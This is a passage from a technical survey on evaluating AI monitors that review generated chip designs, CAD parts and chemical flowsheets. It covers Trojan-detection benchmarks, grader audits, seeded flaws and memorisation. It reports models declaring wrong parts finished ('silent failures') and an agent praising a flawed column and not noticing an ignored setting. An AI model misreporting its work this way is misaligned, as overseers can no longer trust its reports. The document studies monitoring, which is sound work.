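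*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps a detector to train on siblings of the test design, meaning other designs built on the same host circuit. Trust-Hub, the standard public collection of trojaned designs, reuses a small number of host circuits. The researchers trained conventional classifiers on 49,124 gates from 16 Trust-Hub netlists built on five hosts, and changed only which gates they held back for testing.

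| Held back for testing | Random forest F1 | XGBoost F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random gates from all netlists | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One whole netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Every version of one host circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

The classifiers lost about half of their apparent skill when the host circuit was new. Skill fell for all five hosts, but five are too few to estimate how large the drop would be elsewhere, and the classifiers were not language models.

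Tests are also easy when the trojan types are known in advance. A 2025 contest asked entrants to find ten types of trojan in gate-level netlists. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes a short set of rules for those ten types, with no machine learning, that averaged 2.957 out of 3 on the contest's hidden trojaned designs. The program only checks for ten patterns, with no broader analysis of the design, so it would presumably miss other types of trojan.

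Language models may recognise public designs too. When Efe and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the netlist of a public serial-port controller with every name removed, it rewrote the netlist as compact RTL in four of five attempts. After they changed the controller's behaviour in four places, all five of its attempts stayed close to a gate-by-gate copy, which suggests that Sonnet had been recalling the public code. Claude Haiku 5.5 could rewrite the public version of an audio interface and also succeeded in all ten attempts on a changed version, so the same kind of test gave no sign that it relied on recall.

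Scores on public trojan benchmarks are therefore best treated as upper limits on how well a monitor would do with unfamiliar work. To get a fairer estimate, evaluators can keep all versions of a design on the same side of the train-test split, include unpublished designs, and change the specifications of public designs so that a remembered version is no longer correct. Public designs in the training data are a problem in every field, but chip code has an unusually good remedy because equivalence checking can prove that a changed design behaves differently from the original.

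### Source code and netlists

A monitor should read the source code wherever possible. Efe and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 with 19 questions about the behaviour of one small controller, using 42 versions of the design that they had proved equivalent. The versions ranged from the bare netlist to the designer's own RTL, all with meaningful names removed. Haiku answered 44% of the questions correctly for versions close to the netlist, 82–87% for compact rewritten versions and 79% for the designer's code. Because the versions were equivalent, these differences came from how each one was written. The experiment covered only one design and one model, but the gap is large.

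In a second test, Haiku made a requested change correctly in ten of ten attempts on compact code and seven of ten on netlists. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Netlist-based detectors have had trouble with false alarms. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) recalculated the results of a well-known method that finds 82.6% of trojan gates and put its precision at 5.13%, meaning about 19 of every 20 gates it flags are false alarms. In the *TrojanLoC* comparison, a netlist-based detector scored an F1 of 0.88 on trojaned modules, slightly below the roughly 0.89 it would have scored by flagging every module. It could not be run on another 21% of the designs because they were fragments of larger designs and would not synthesise on their own.

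RTL source is probably the most readable native format among the fields covered so far, since it is compact text and describes behaviour directly. Netlists fail the readability test for unaided models, so an evaluation of flaws that arise after synthesis would have to provide the monitor with tools to trace signals and compare the netlist with the source.

### Realism and transfer

Real blocks are far larger than the ones in trojan tests. *AgentDV* (2026) lists the sizes of several from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip.

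| Block | TrojanWhisper | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Serial port | 430 lines | 9,731 lines in 30 modules |
| AES encryption | 768 lines | 27,591 lines in 75 modules |

The OpenTitan counts include shared code that the blocks depend on, but a reviewer may need to read that code too. The average module in *TrojanLoC* has only about 110 lines. A monitor that does well on one short module may struggle when a requirement depends on how several modules interact.

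Models can find some faults in larger designs. Liu and colleagues describe a system that traced failures in a 19,000-line processor core and ranked the correct location first for 24 bugs, compared with seven for an earlier method. However, the system started from a program that had visibly gone wrong, and a monitor usually doesn't have a visible failure to start from.

RTL does well on realism because its native files are plain text, public repositories hold complete blocks that engineers wrote for real chips, and the free tools perform the same kinds of checks as commercial ones. A good task would be to write or change one module inside an OpenTitan block, with the rest of the block available to both the designer and the monitor. The formal proof could cover that module, while simulation covers the whole block.

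The work is also close to what firms are starting to automate. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all advertise agents that write RTL and build or run its tests, according to vendor material that Liu and colleagues collected. Results about reviewing single modules should transfer well to that setting because the agents and the sandbox would use the same languages and similar checks.

Transfer is weaker for the stages after the code is finished. RTL simulation treats each tick as instantaneous and ignores heat, voltage and the time signals take to cross the chip. A design can be proved correct and still fail because a signal arrives too late. Liu and colleagues point out that an out-of-date timing constraints file is enough to cause timing violations, even when the main design file is present. An evaluation that stops at RTL cannot test whether a monitor would notice that file, so evaluators who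 care about finished chips should add the constraints to the submission and run a timing analysis on the synthesised netlist.

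## Mechanical CAD

Formal tools can prove what a chip module does, but a bracket or flange is mostly defined by its shape. A part with very nearly the right shape can still be useless, so mechanical parts are harder to check than they look, even though software can measure their shape almost exactly.

### The forms a part can take

Parametric code describes a part as a series of steps, such as drawing a circle, extruding it into a disc and drilling holes, with the dimensions as named variables. CadQuery and build123d are Python libraries for writing such code. In professional programs such as SolidWorks and Siemens NX, engineers usually create the steps in a graphical interface, and the native file stores them as an editable list of features. FreeCAD is an open-source program that works the same way.

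A STEP file stores the finished shape as exact surfaces. A round hole, for example, is a cylindrical surface with a radius and an axis. Engineers use STEP files to exchange parts between programs, but the files normally omit the operations that produced the shape. A mesh approximates the surface with flat triangles, so a round hole becomes a many-sided one. A rendered image shows the part from one direction and contains no dimensions unless someone adds them.

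CadQuery, build123d and FreeCAD all rely on OpenCascade, a geometry kernel, which is a software library that constructs solids and performs calculations on their surfaces. The kernel can check whether a solid is valid and closed, and calculate its outer dimensions, volume, surface area and centre of mass. It can also list the radius, axis and length of every cylindrical face, and calculate how much two parts overlap.

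A checker still has to identify which faces form a hole. The program by Rodrigues and colleagues groups cylindrical faces that share a radius and an axis, then merges groups whose lengths overlap. It therefore counts two half-cylinders that meet along a seam as one hole, and two bearing seats at different depths on the same axis as separate holes.

A workshop may receive only the STEP file, so evaluators who accept code should run it themselves and confirm that it produces the same solid as the submitted file.

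### A flange that does not fit

Suppose a brief asks for a flange, a disc that bolts to a matching disc to join two pipes. It should be 130 mm across, with a 50 mm bore and six 9 mm holes for 8 mm (M8) bolts. The hole centres should lie on a circle 100 mm in diameter, called the bolt circle. The submitted flange has a 97 mm bolt circle, so each hole is 1.5 mm too close to the middle.

A bolt can sit up to 0.5 mm off-centre in a 9 mm hole. With 9 mm holes in both flanges, the bolts tolerate a mismatch of

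(9 − 8)/2 + (9 − 8)/2 = 1.0 mm.

A mismatch of 1.5 mm leaves an opening 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 mm wide, so an 8 mm bolt will not go through. Sliding the flange sideways improves the alignment at one bolt but worsens it at the opposite one.

Many benchmarks score a part by its overlap with a reference. The usual measure is intersection over union, the volume that the two solids share divided by the volume that they cover together:

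IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

| Check | Result for the 97 mm bolt circle |
|---|---|
| Valid, closed solid | Pass |
| Outer dimensions | Unchanged |
| Volume, surface area, centre of mass | Unchanged |
| IoU with the correct flange | 98.5% |
| Distance from each hole to the centre | Fail: 48.5 mm instead of 50 mm |
| Trial assembly with the matching flange | Fail: the widest bolt that fits is 7.5 mm |

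The IoU is high because the holes are small compared with the disc. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to similarity scores, because they can miss a bolt pattern a millimetre off.

Adding dimension checks helps, but only if a missed dimension can fail the part. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026, all at the CAD company gNucleus AI) scores FreeCAD models on both similarity and named dimensions. Its scorer would give the flange full marks for volume, surface area and moments of inertia, but would detect that the bolt circle is 3% off, since the usual tolerance is 1%. If the brief listed ten or more dimensions, though, the dimension score would still be at least 0.9 with one wrong value. Partial credit is reasonable for ranking AI models, but the wrong bolt circle makes this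 flange unusable.

Similarity scores can also penalise good parts. Two of the systems that Chen and colleagues tested met all 44 dimensions checked on a connector but scored only 0.265 for similarity. Their parts may have had faults outside those dimensions. However, the scorer compares the centres of faces, so even an identical shape can lose marks if the designer constructed it differently.

### Measuring before claiming

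Rodrigues and colleagues check each part's measured properties instead of using a similarity score. Their 13 tasks have 122 checks in total, and a part has to pass all of its own checks. Five tasks are parts with one main feature, such as a washer, six are parts with several features, such as a stepped shaft, and two are edits to existing code.

The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max. The researchers tested the two set-ups described earlier (a single pass without feedback and one with mandatory measurement) and a third in which one model acted as planner, coder and checker. The checker received the brief and the measurements. Each set-up had 156 attempts.

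| | Single pass | Measure before claiming | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |
| Attempts declared finished | 98.1% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| Declared parts that were correct | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |

In the single pass, 55 of the 153 parts that models declared finished were wrong. Only 22 of them count as silent failures, because the other 33 never became valid solids.

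The rule about claiming seems to matter more than the measurements. Models' declared parts were correct 68% of the time under the looser rule described earlier and 96% of the time under the stricter one. The looser rule let models skip the final measurements. The benefit of the stricter rule varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from four silent failures in 39 single-pass attempts to none under the stricter rule, while Qwen3.7-Max went from three to two.

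Across all three set-ups, 19 of the 31 silent failures came from two tasks, the ambiguous L-shaped bracket and a plate whose bolt holes needed wider recesses for the bolt heads. Without the bracket, the silent failure rate falls to 11.1% for the single pass, 1.4% with mandatory measurement, and zero for the three-role set-up. An evaluator who reused these tasks would mostly be measuring how models handle recesses and brackets.

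The checker role is the closest thing in the study to a monitor. The runs ended with 103 valid parts, seven of them wrong. The checker accepted four of the seven and held back 11 of the 96 correct parts. Its stated confidence separated correct parts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68. Seven wrong parts are too few for a reliable estimate, and they were probably harder to catch than average because the checker had already sent other faulty parts back for repair. Still, the checker made these errors with exact measurements and the brief available, so the comparison was not trivial for it.

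### Auditing the grader

In the blind audit described earlier, the engineer and the grader agreed on 82.7% of 81 parts. Some agreement would occur by chance, so Rodrigues and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They obtained κ = 0.64, which implies that chance alone would produce about 52% agreement. Without the bracket, agreement was 93.5% and κ rose to 0.87.

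The full sample missed the study plan's target of at least 0.8. The higher figure is a fair estimate of how good the grader would be if someone rewrote the ambiguous brief, but the lower one better predicts what evaluators will get from their first set of briefs, since they won't know in advance which ones an engineer will read differently.

The researchers hardened the grader by having it measure hole depth and each hole's distance from the centre of its pattern, and check whether the holes were evenly spaced. The new version also checked the position of the centre of mass, which can reveal a mirrored part or a feature on the wrong face. It counted separate bodies and required the volume to be within 8% of the expected value.

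Only 18 of 519 verdicts changed, but the original grader had missed 35% of the 48 silent failures. Evaluators should therefore expect to revise a new CAD grader after an engineer has looked for gaps in it.

### Changing a dimension

Parametric code should still work when a colleague changes one of its numbers. Two 2026 benchmarks, both called CADEngBench and with two authors in common, test for this. The smaller *CADEngBench*, by Singh and Dubey, has 40 CadQuery tasks. A specialised model called CADCoder wrote code that produced valid geometry on 39 of them, but only two of its parts behaved correctly when the parameters changed, and only one passed every test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of five models, passed every test on 22 tasks.

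*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) is the larger benchmark, with 300 parts and 150 pairs of parts. Eight models wrote 2,400 programs, of which 1,030 produced a valid solid. Of those solids, 58% missed at least one stated engineering requirement. The models had one attempt at each task and no feedback, and they included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer among the strongest.

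After checking the original part, Singh and colleagues rebuilt it with several values of one named dimension and checked that nothing else had moved. The best model passed on 41% of parts. In one failure, the code had tied the bolt circle and the base of a cone to the flange's radius. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 MPa in the generated part and 1.15 MPa in the reference. A held-out check that measures the part only at its delivered size would pass such a part, so evaluators who accept parametric code should rebuild it at a few other sizes.

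### Checking strength

Finite-element analysis, the method described for building frames, can also calculate stress and movement in a solid part. The checker fixes some surfaces, applies loads to others and runs a solver. Singh and colleagues use CalculiX, a free solver, on 164 of their parts. For each result q, such as the largest displacement, they compare the generated part with the reference by

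δ = |ln(q_generated / q_reference)|,

leaving out a small constant that keeps values near zero from causing trouble. A part that moves 10% more than the reference has a δ of about 0.095.

As with building frames, the solver itself was reliable, failing in five of 1,809 attempts. Another 573 attempts failed earlier because the program could not mesh the part or find the surfaces to load, and 554 produced a solution that broke a limit or disagreed with the reference. Only about a third of the comparable cases passed.

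Comparing stresses with a reference has a drawback similar to comparing shapes, because a stiffer part that would work well can count as wrong. Son and colleagues instead check each design against limits in its brief. Their 50 briefs come from sources such as patents, supplier datasheets and engineering standards, and each asks for a complete STEP file, often with several parts. The frame of an off-road vehicle, for example, must keep the stress in its tubes below 246.7 MPa and move no more than 25 mm near the driver's helmet.

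None of the 400 first attempts by agents based on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met every requirement. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 received feedback on which requirements its design failed and, later, by how much. It met every requirement on nine of the 50 briefs within ten attempts.

Those nine successes show that a failed check is hard to interpret. Three of the designs already had mostly the right physics but had failed because labels were missing, such as the name of a measured quantity or the mass. The fourth, a spacecraft panel, kept the same outline while its mass fell from about 70 to 4.2 kg per square metre, so pictures of the exterior would not show the change.

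The designer in this benchmark also supplies the labels that mark where loads and supports apply. Evaluators should set these labels themselves, or at least verify them, because an analysis with misplaced loads is weak evidence about the part. The 97 mm flange would probably pass a strength check even with correctly placed loads, since moving the holes by 1.5 mm barely changes the stress.

### Checking motion

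*Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to design 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, winches and alarm clocks, and tests the designs in a physics simulator. Each brief describes what the mechanism must do but leaves the design open. A language model adapts a fixed test to each design, for instance by identifying which part is the winch's handle. An ordinary program then uses the simulated forces and positions to decide whether the mechanism passed.

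GPT-6 Astra completed 22 of the 46 tasks when it had the full set of tests and detailed feedback, and Grok 4.6 completed 19. When the models had the simulator but chose their own tests, Astra completed 8 and Grok completed 10. In one of these runs, Astra tested an alarm clock's timekeeping and striker separately but never tested the whole sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm. In the clock it delivered, the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever.

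The simulations are also limited because they can replace the contact between gear teeth with a simpler coupling, and they detect collisions only at sampled positions. A language model sets up the final tests, so evaluators would need to check some of the set-ups by hand before trusting the verdicts.

In mechanical CAD, a grader can reliably check the dimensions of single parts if it measures every feature in the brief. It can also check strength under a few stated loads. Checking moving mechanisms takes much more work, and the verdicts are less certain.

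### Code, drawings and pictures

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read the same part from rendered images and from code. Its dataset has 17,900 CadQuery programs from 106 families of parts, such as gears, springs and brackets. It asked each of 2,400 questions about counts and proportions twice, once with the images and once with the code.

The best model answered 58.7% of the questions correctly from the images, while the best score from the code was about 84%. Accuracy with a blank image was 37.5%, so models can guess many of the answers, and the images added only about 21 points.

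A monitor could answer all of these questions correctly and still miss the flange's flaw, because the benchmark accepts ratios within 5% of the right answer and the bolt circle is only 3% too small. If the flange filled an image 1,000 pixels wide, each hole would be less than 12 pixels out of place.

Engineering drawings differ in showing the dimensions. Chen and colleagues had models rebuild 40 parts from drawings. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 84.7% on their combined score, compared with 62.6% for Claude Opus 5 in the same harness. Rebuilding a part differs from reviewing it, but both require a model to read most of the dimensions correctly.

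None of these studies tests how well a model reads a raw STEP file. The file is text, but the flange's bolt circle would not appear in it as a number. A reader would have to find the six cylinders, follow references to the coordinates of their axes and calculate the distances. A kernel does this almost instantly, so it makes sense to give the monitor a table of measured features along with any code.

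Models can therefore read parts as code and probably as tables of measurements, and the newest models can also use dimensioned drawings. Plain rendered images should only supplement these formats. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that designers hardly needed images either. Astra completed 20 mechanisms without any visual access, compared with 22 with it.

### Honest work and realistic parts

Models can do the honest task for simple parts. In the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 39 attempts right when measurement was mandatory. Tasks this easy are useful for checking whether a strong model ever delivers a bad part, because nearly every failure would stand out.

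Harder tasks are also available. Chen and colleagues tested 13 recent combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks. On 85 of the tasks, no combination got a perfect score. Some of the imperfect parts were probably still acceptable, because a perfect score also requires close similarity to the reference. Choosing tasks between these extremes makes it easier to get enough sound designs without making the work trivial.

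Most of the available parts are small. The reference models in that benchmark take about seven modelling steps on average and at most 20. The parts in *BenchCAD* come from templates rather than company projects. About half the part families take their dimensions from published standards, but they lack the manufacturing tolerances and assembly information that a real project would include.

Designs by people are a better source for an audit test. Singh and colleagues took 141 of their parts and all of their pairs from public collections of models made in Autodesk Fusion 360, a commercial CAD program. Rodrigues and colleagues released every graded attempt, including 56 valid parts that failed a check. Evaluators could test a monitor on these honest errors, excluding the disputed brackets, before they seed any flaws.

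Mechanical CAD tasks are moderately realistic. They use the same kinds of kernels and STEP files that engineers use, but the parts are simple, and code often replaces the feature list of a professional program. Evaluators could make a task more realistic by supplying an existing assembly and asking for one new part that fits it. For the flange, they would supply the matching flange, and the checker could test the fit directly.

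### What remains unchecked

Assemblies are the largest gap. Rodrigues et al. and Chen et al. test only single parts. Singh et al. gave models two bodies and asked how they connect, and the best model identified the right joint, position and motion for 16% of 120 pairs. The grading may be somewhat too strict, because the source files do not list every joint that would work. Checking the dimensions of a single part cannot reveal how small errors add up across an assembly. If ten plates in a stack are each 0.1 mm too thick, each may be within tolerance while the stack is 1 mm too tall.

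Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, often at stresses that a part could easily carry once. None of these benchmarks describes a check for it. The number of load cycles that a part survives falls steeply with stress, roughly as

N ∝ 1/σᵐ.

Design codes commonly treat the fatigue life of welded steel as inversely proportional to the cube of the stress, so a 20% higher stress shortens the life by about 42%. The part could still pass a check against a single static load. Cracks also tend to start where the stress is highest, such as at a sharp inside corner. Singh and colleagues compare the 95th percentile of stress, which excludes false peaks caused by the mesh but can also exclude real ones. They compare stress concentration only for some types of load.

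Manufacturability receives only basic checks. Singh and colleagues require walls at least 1 mm thick and holes at least 2 mm wide and no deeper than eight times their diameter. A part can meet all three rules and still have a pocket that no cutting tool can reach. Rodrigues and colleagues use tolerances to check whether a CAD model matches the brief, not whether a shaft will fit its bearing, which can depend on hundredths of a millimetre.

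Results should transfer well to reviewing the dimensions of single parts, because workshops receive the same kinds of files and inspectors measure many of the same features. But models have probably seen thousands of washers and flanges in training, so they may make more errors on unfamiliar parts. For mechanisms, Zhang, Huang and colleagues 3D-printed and assembled a few of the designs, including a working two-digit counter, but they did not measure how often designs that pass in simulation work when built. Until someone measures this, a pass in simulation is weak evidence about parts that depend on friction, wear or a close fit.

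## Chemical process flowsheets

A workshop can print a small mechanism to test it, but even a trial chemical plant is expensive to build. Chemical engineers therefore compare designs in a simulator, which calculates what should flow through every pipe. A program can easily check most of that arithmetic, but it is harder to check whether the simulator correctly predicts how the chemicals behave.

### Units, streams and recycles

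A flowsheet describes a plant as units connected by streams. Units are processing steps such as mixers, heaters, reactors and distillation columns. Each stream has a flow rate, a composition, a temperature and a pressure. The designer sets operating conditions, such as the temperature of a reactor.

Many plants have recycles, which send unused material back to an earlier unit. A recycle loop usually needs a purge, a stream that removes some of the material so that impurities don't build up.

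A steady-state simulator assumes that nothing in the plant changes over time. Whatever enters a unit must then leave it, apart from what reactions produce or consume. The simulator combines these balances with equations for energy and for the equilibrium between liquid and vapour. Before it can solve them, the designer has to fix enough values to bring the degrees of freedom to zero:

degrees of freedom = remaining unknowns − independent equations.

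Some simulators solve all the equations together. Others solve one unit after another. In a recycle loop, the first unit depends on a stream that the simulator has not calculated yet, so the simulator starts with an estimate of that stream, calculates each unit in the loop, and replaces the estimate with the result.

Suppose 100 kmol/h of fresh feed enters a reactor that converts half of whatever it receives, and the rest returns to the inlet. (A kilomole, or kmol, is a fixed number of molecules, about 32 kg of methanol or 18 kg of water.) A guess R for the recycle leads to a new value of

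R_new = 0.5 × (100 + R).

Starting from zero, the recycle goes to 50, 75, 87.5 and so on towards 100. The simulation has converged when successive values differ by less than a set tolerance.

If the feed also carried 1 kmol/h of an impurity that never reacts, and the loop had no purge, the impurity's flow would grow by 1 kmol/h on every pass and the simulation would never converge. Failure to converge can therefore be a sign of a real design fault, though it can also result from a poor first guess.

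A converged flowsheet satisfies its equations for the values and chemical data the designer entered, but those inputs may still contradict the brief. The structural frame had the same problem: the solver analysed it correctly, but under the wrong load.

### The simulators

The process simulators IDAES and DWSIM are easier choices for a sandbox than AVEVA Process Simulation and Aspen HYSYS, which need commercial licences, or Chemasim, which is the in-house simulator of the chemical company BASF. IDAES is an open-source Python library that lets users inspect every equation in a model. DWSIM is free and has a graphical interface. *Sketch2Simulation* (Bahamdan, Hedengren and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 system that used DWSIM to validate plant diagrams generated from text.

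### Separating methanol from water

Suppose a brief asks for a distillation column that separates 100 kmol/h of an equal mixture of methanol and water. Methanol boils at a lower temperature than water, so it collects in the vapour at the top. The column must deliver 50 kmol/h of distillate (the condensed vapour) containing at least 98% methanol.

| Stream (kmol/h) | Total | Methanol | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
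| Feed | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Distillate | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Bottoms | 50 | 1 | 49 |

The column recovers 49 of the 50 kmol/h of methanol, and both components balance. The brief has to specify the product flow as well as the purity, because a column that delivered only 10 kmol/h at 98% would meet the purity requirement but recover less than a fifth of the methanol.

The balance doesn't show whether a real column can achieve this split. That depends on the property model, which predicts the composition of the vapour above a given liquid. The simplest property model is Raoult's law,

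y = x · Pˢᵃᵗ / P,

where x and y are a component's shares of the liquid and the vapour, Pˢᵃᵗ is the vapour pressure of the pure component and P is the total pressure. Methanol and water depart from this law. Liang, Groll and Sin (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, recommend a more accurate model such as NRTL, which multiplies the right-hand side by a correction factor fitted to measurements.

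If the liquid on a tray near the top of the column is 95% methanol at atmospheric pressure, Raoult's law predicts vapour with about 98.7% methanol, which would meet the brief's 98% once condensed. Published measurements give about 97.9%, just short of the requirement. At 97.9%, the distillate would contain 48.95 kmol/h of methanol and the bottoms 1.05, so the balance would close just as well. A simulator that relied on Raoult's law could therefore converge on a column that falls short of 98% in practice.

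The checker therefore needs either its own property model, with parameters from a separate source, or a table of measured data. Entering the designer's parameters in a second simulator would test only the solver. Before grading designs, evaluators should confirm that the checker reproduces published measurements across the whole range of compositions in the column.

The brief should also limit the column's energy use. Designers can raise purity by returning more of the condensed vapour to the column, but this returned liquid, called reflux, has to be boiled again. In one test by Liang and colleagues, raising the ratio of reflux to distillate from 1.0 to 1.45 increased methanol purity from 84.2% to 95.1% and heating by about 6%. In *Context is all you need*, an agent without such a limit separated acetone from chloroform with a column of 120 stages and a reflux ratio of 40.

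Flowsheets are easy to check for balances, purity, recovery and energy use if good measurements exist for the mixture. Without them, a held-out check can be as wrong as the design.

### What the 2026 studies measured

Five studies from 2026 had language models build flowsheets, but they defined success differently. Liang and colleagues connected Claude Sonnet 4 to AVEVA Process Simulation. *From Text to Simulation* (Tian, Du and colleagues, 2026) used four GPT-4o agents to turn written descriptions into files for a simulator the team had developed. The BASF study paired two Claude Opus 4.6 agents, one to design the process and one to write it as Chemasim code. Bahamdan and colleagues converted pictures of process diagrams into HYSYS models. *CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used seven agents, three of them fine-tuned for the task, to build IDAES models from written requests and diagrams.

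| Study | Test | Execution | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | One water–methanol column | Ran, with some manual steps | Researchers' own judgement |
| Tian and colleagues | 1,000 process descriptions | 80.3% converged | No reference answers; a language model rated quality |
| *Context is all you need* | Five case studies | Three worked, two failed at the design stage | Compared with the agents' own estimates |
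| Bahamdan and colleagues | Four diagrams | All four ran | Structure compared with the diagram |
| Zhang and colleagues | 82 held-out requests | 91.5% passed every stage | Structure compared with a reference |

None of these scores depends on plant data or an independent property model.

The largest test mainly measured convergence. Tian and colleagues report that human experts got every design to converge but took an average of 8,302 seconds (about 2.3 hours), while the agents took about 15 minutes. The best competing agent system produced converging designs for 49.2% of the descriptions, and GPT-4o alone did so for 23.4%.

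Tian and colleagues also had one of the workflow's own agents rate every design for cost, environmental impact, safety, technical feasibility and layout. They multiplied the combined rating by 0.3 if the simulation failed, so the overall scores largely follow the convergence rates. Neither measure tests whether a converged design met the requirements in its description.

One run by Liang and colleagues shows the difference. From a single prompt, the agent set up a column that converged and produced distillate with 99.49% methanol. The product flows of 5.68 and 4.32 kg/s added up to the feed of 10 kg/s, and the agent called the separation excellent. But the bottoms contained only 89.68% water, and by these figures more than 11% of the methanol left with it. The design broke no stated requirement, because the prompt had set no target for purity or recovery, but it would have failed the brief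 in the example above, which allows a loss of only 2%.

Comparing a model's structure with a reference is a stricter test than checking that it runs, though it leaves out the operating conditions. Bahamdan and colleagues made this comparison using F1 scores, which penalise both missing and invented items. The two simpler diagrams scored a perfect 1.00 for units, streams and connections. The largest, an aromatics plant with 14 units, ran in HYSYS even though the model lacked a recycle stream and took another stream from the wrong place. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the design is sound, because a model that faithfully copies a faulty diagram gets full marks.

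In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a request succeeded only if the model passed checks on its connections, chemical data and degrees of freedom, and the solver then finished properly. The F1 scores for the full system were 0.82 for units, 0.79 for streams and 0.78 for connections. A comparison system modelled on *Sketch2Simulation* succeeded on 76.8% of requests but scored only 0.29 for connections. Some of its layouts may have been valid alternatives to the reference, but a high success rate doesn't imply that the plant has the expected structure.

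One published demonstration, a methanol plant, passed every stage although it purged 99.99% of the gas it could have recycled to the reactor. The listed flows imply that about 40% of the methanol reaching the separator left with the purge. The purge setting may have been a starting point for later optimisation, but a held-out check on methanol recovery would have flagged the loss.

The BASF researchers replaced the names of the chemicals with letters, so their design agent could not recall a published process. In the three successful case studies, the simulated flows agreed well with the agent's earlier estimates. This shows that the plans worked under Chemasim's property model, but it doesn't show that the model was accurate.

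### Simulator files, text notations and diagrams

A monitor can read some simulator files directly. A complete water–methanol column in Chemasim takes about a dozen lines, with German keywords. One example in the BASF study specifies 16 stages, a feed of 50,000 kg/h containing 18% water, and a bottoms flow of 9,000 kg/h. A reader can calculate that the bottoms flow equals the water in the feed and check every number against the brief. IDAES models are Python code, so a monitor should be able to read them too.

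Commercial simulators usually store more than a monitor can usefully read at once. The AVEVA file for a single column contained 2,006 variables. Liang and colleagues' agent retrieved 356 of them through its tools and reported 30 values and settings, all correct. A monitor would need similar search tools or an exported table of streams and settings.

SFILES is a text notation that writes a flowsheet as a string of units and connections. In simplified form, the methanol column would be

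(raw)(dist)[(prod)](prod),

which means that raw material enters a distillation column and two products leave it. The notation is compact, and a monitor could use it to spot a missing recycle. However, this string would be the same whether the distillate contained 98% methanol or 80%, so it cannot reveal a flaw in an operating condition or property model. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about using such notations to build simulations, because they leave out decisions that the simulator needs.

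Process flow diagrams show the connections clearly but often omit details. The diagrams that Bahamdan and colleagues used had unlabelled pumps, missing stream names and places where pipes merged without a mixer. One diagram left out a connection between two vessels, and the system correctly supplied it. Filling in such gaps is helpful when building a model, but a reviewer who does the same could overlook a connection that was missing from the design itself.

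Diagrams still helped alongside text. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, success fell from 91.5% to 25.6%, and the F1 score for streams fell from 0.79 to 0.08. These were building tasks, and none of the five studies tested how well a model reviews the same flowsheet in different formats.

Flowsheets probably pass the readability test if the monitor receives a text model or an exported table of settings and streams, including the property model and its parameters. A diagram also helps, but SFILES alone is not enough.

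### Whether models can do the honest task

Current models can build small flowsheets when they have documentation and can see the simulator's error messages. In the BASF study, Claude models from version 4.5 onward and GPT models from 5.2 onward wrote valid Chemasim code for many units, mostly on the first attempt. Older models often made serious syntax errors. The agent added one unit at a time and ran the simulation after every change, which helped the flowsheet converge.

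Error messages matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues found that 75 of their 82 cases needed at least one round of debugging, and the success rate fell to 18.3% without the debugging agent.

The same study reports much lower success rates when one commercial model took over all seven roles (54.9% for GPT-5 mini and 45.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6). But the team had built the workflow around its own fine-tuned models, so commercial models may do better with a harness designed for them.

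A capable model can still fail at difficult separations. Both failures in the BASF study involved three-component mixtures in which distillation alone can reach only certain compositions. In one, the agent proposed an impossible separation even after a hint. The agent that wrote the Chemasim code could not recover from a physically impossible plan.

None of the five studies reports how often a converged flowsheet fails to meet its design brief, so evaluators would have to measure the rate of these silent failures in a pilot.

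They should also take the results from the solved file rather than the agent's account of its work. In the single-prompt run, Liang and colleagues' agent tried to set the distillate flow to 5 kg/s, although the feed contained about 6.4 kg/s of methanol. AVEVA calculates that flow from other settings, so the instruction had no effect, and the agent carried on without noticing. A monitor that relied on the agent's account might report a flaw that the final design did not contain.

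The field is moderately realistic. Several of the simulators are industrial tools, but the test problems are small. The BASF case studies involve a few units and at most five chemicals, which the researchers describe as typical of the literature. Evaluators could make the problems more realistic by giving the model a complete published flowsheet with a recycle stream and asking it to redesign one section.

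### Choosing harmless processes

Some chemical processes are too dangerous to use as test material, because a collection of convincing flaws in the design of a hazardous plant could help someone damage a real one. Evaluators should avoid highly toxic gases, explosives, reactions that can run out of control, and anything modelled on an identifiable site.

Water–methanol distillation is a good first task because textbooks cover it thoroughly and measured data are plentiful. Methanol is toxic and flammable, but a column that produces 95% methanol instead of 98% gives an attacker nothing useful. Separating ethanol from water and concentrating a sugar solution are also suitable. The seeded flaws should only make the design miss its targets for purity, recovery or energy use, and should never involve protective equipment.

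As with public chip designs, models may have memorized the published solution. Replacing the chemicals' names with letters, as the BASF researchers did, reduces this risk but also hides safety information. Their agent, which saw only letters, chose benzene, a carcinogen, as the solvent to help separate water from dioxane. It is probably better to keep the names and change the feed composition, flow rates and purity targets.

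### What a steady-state flowsheet leaves out

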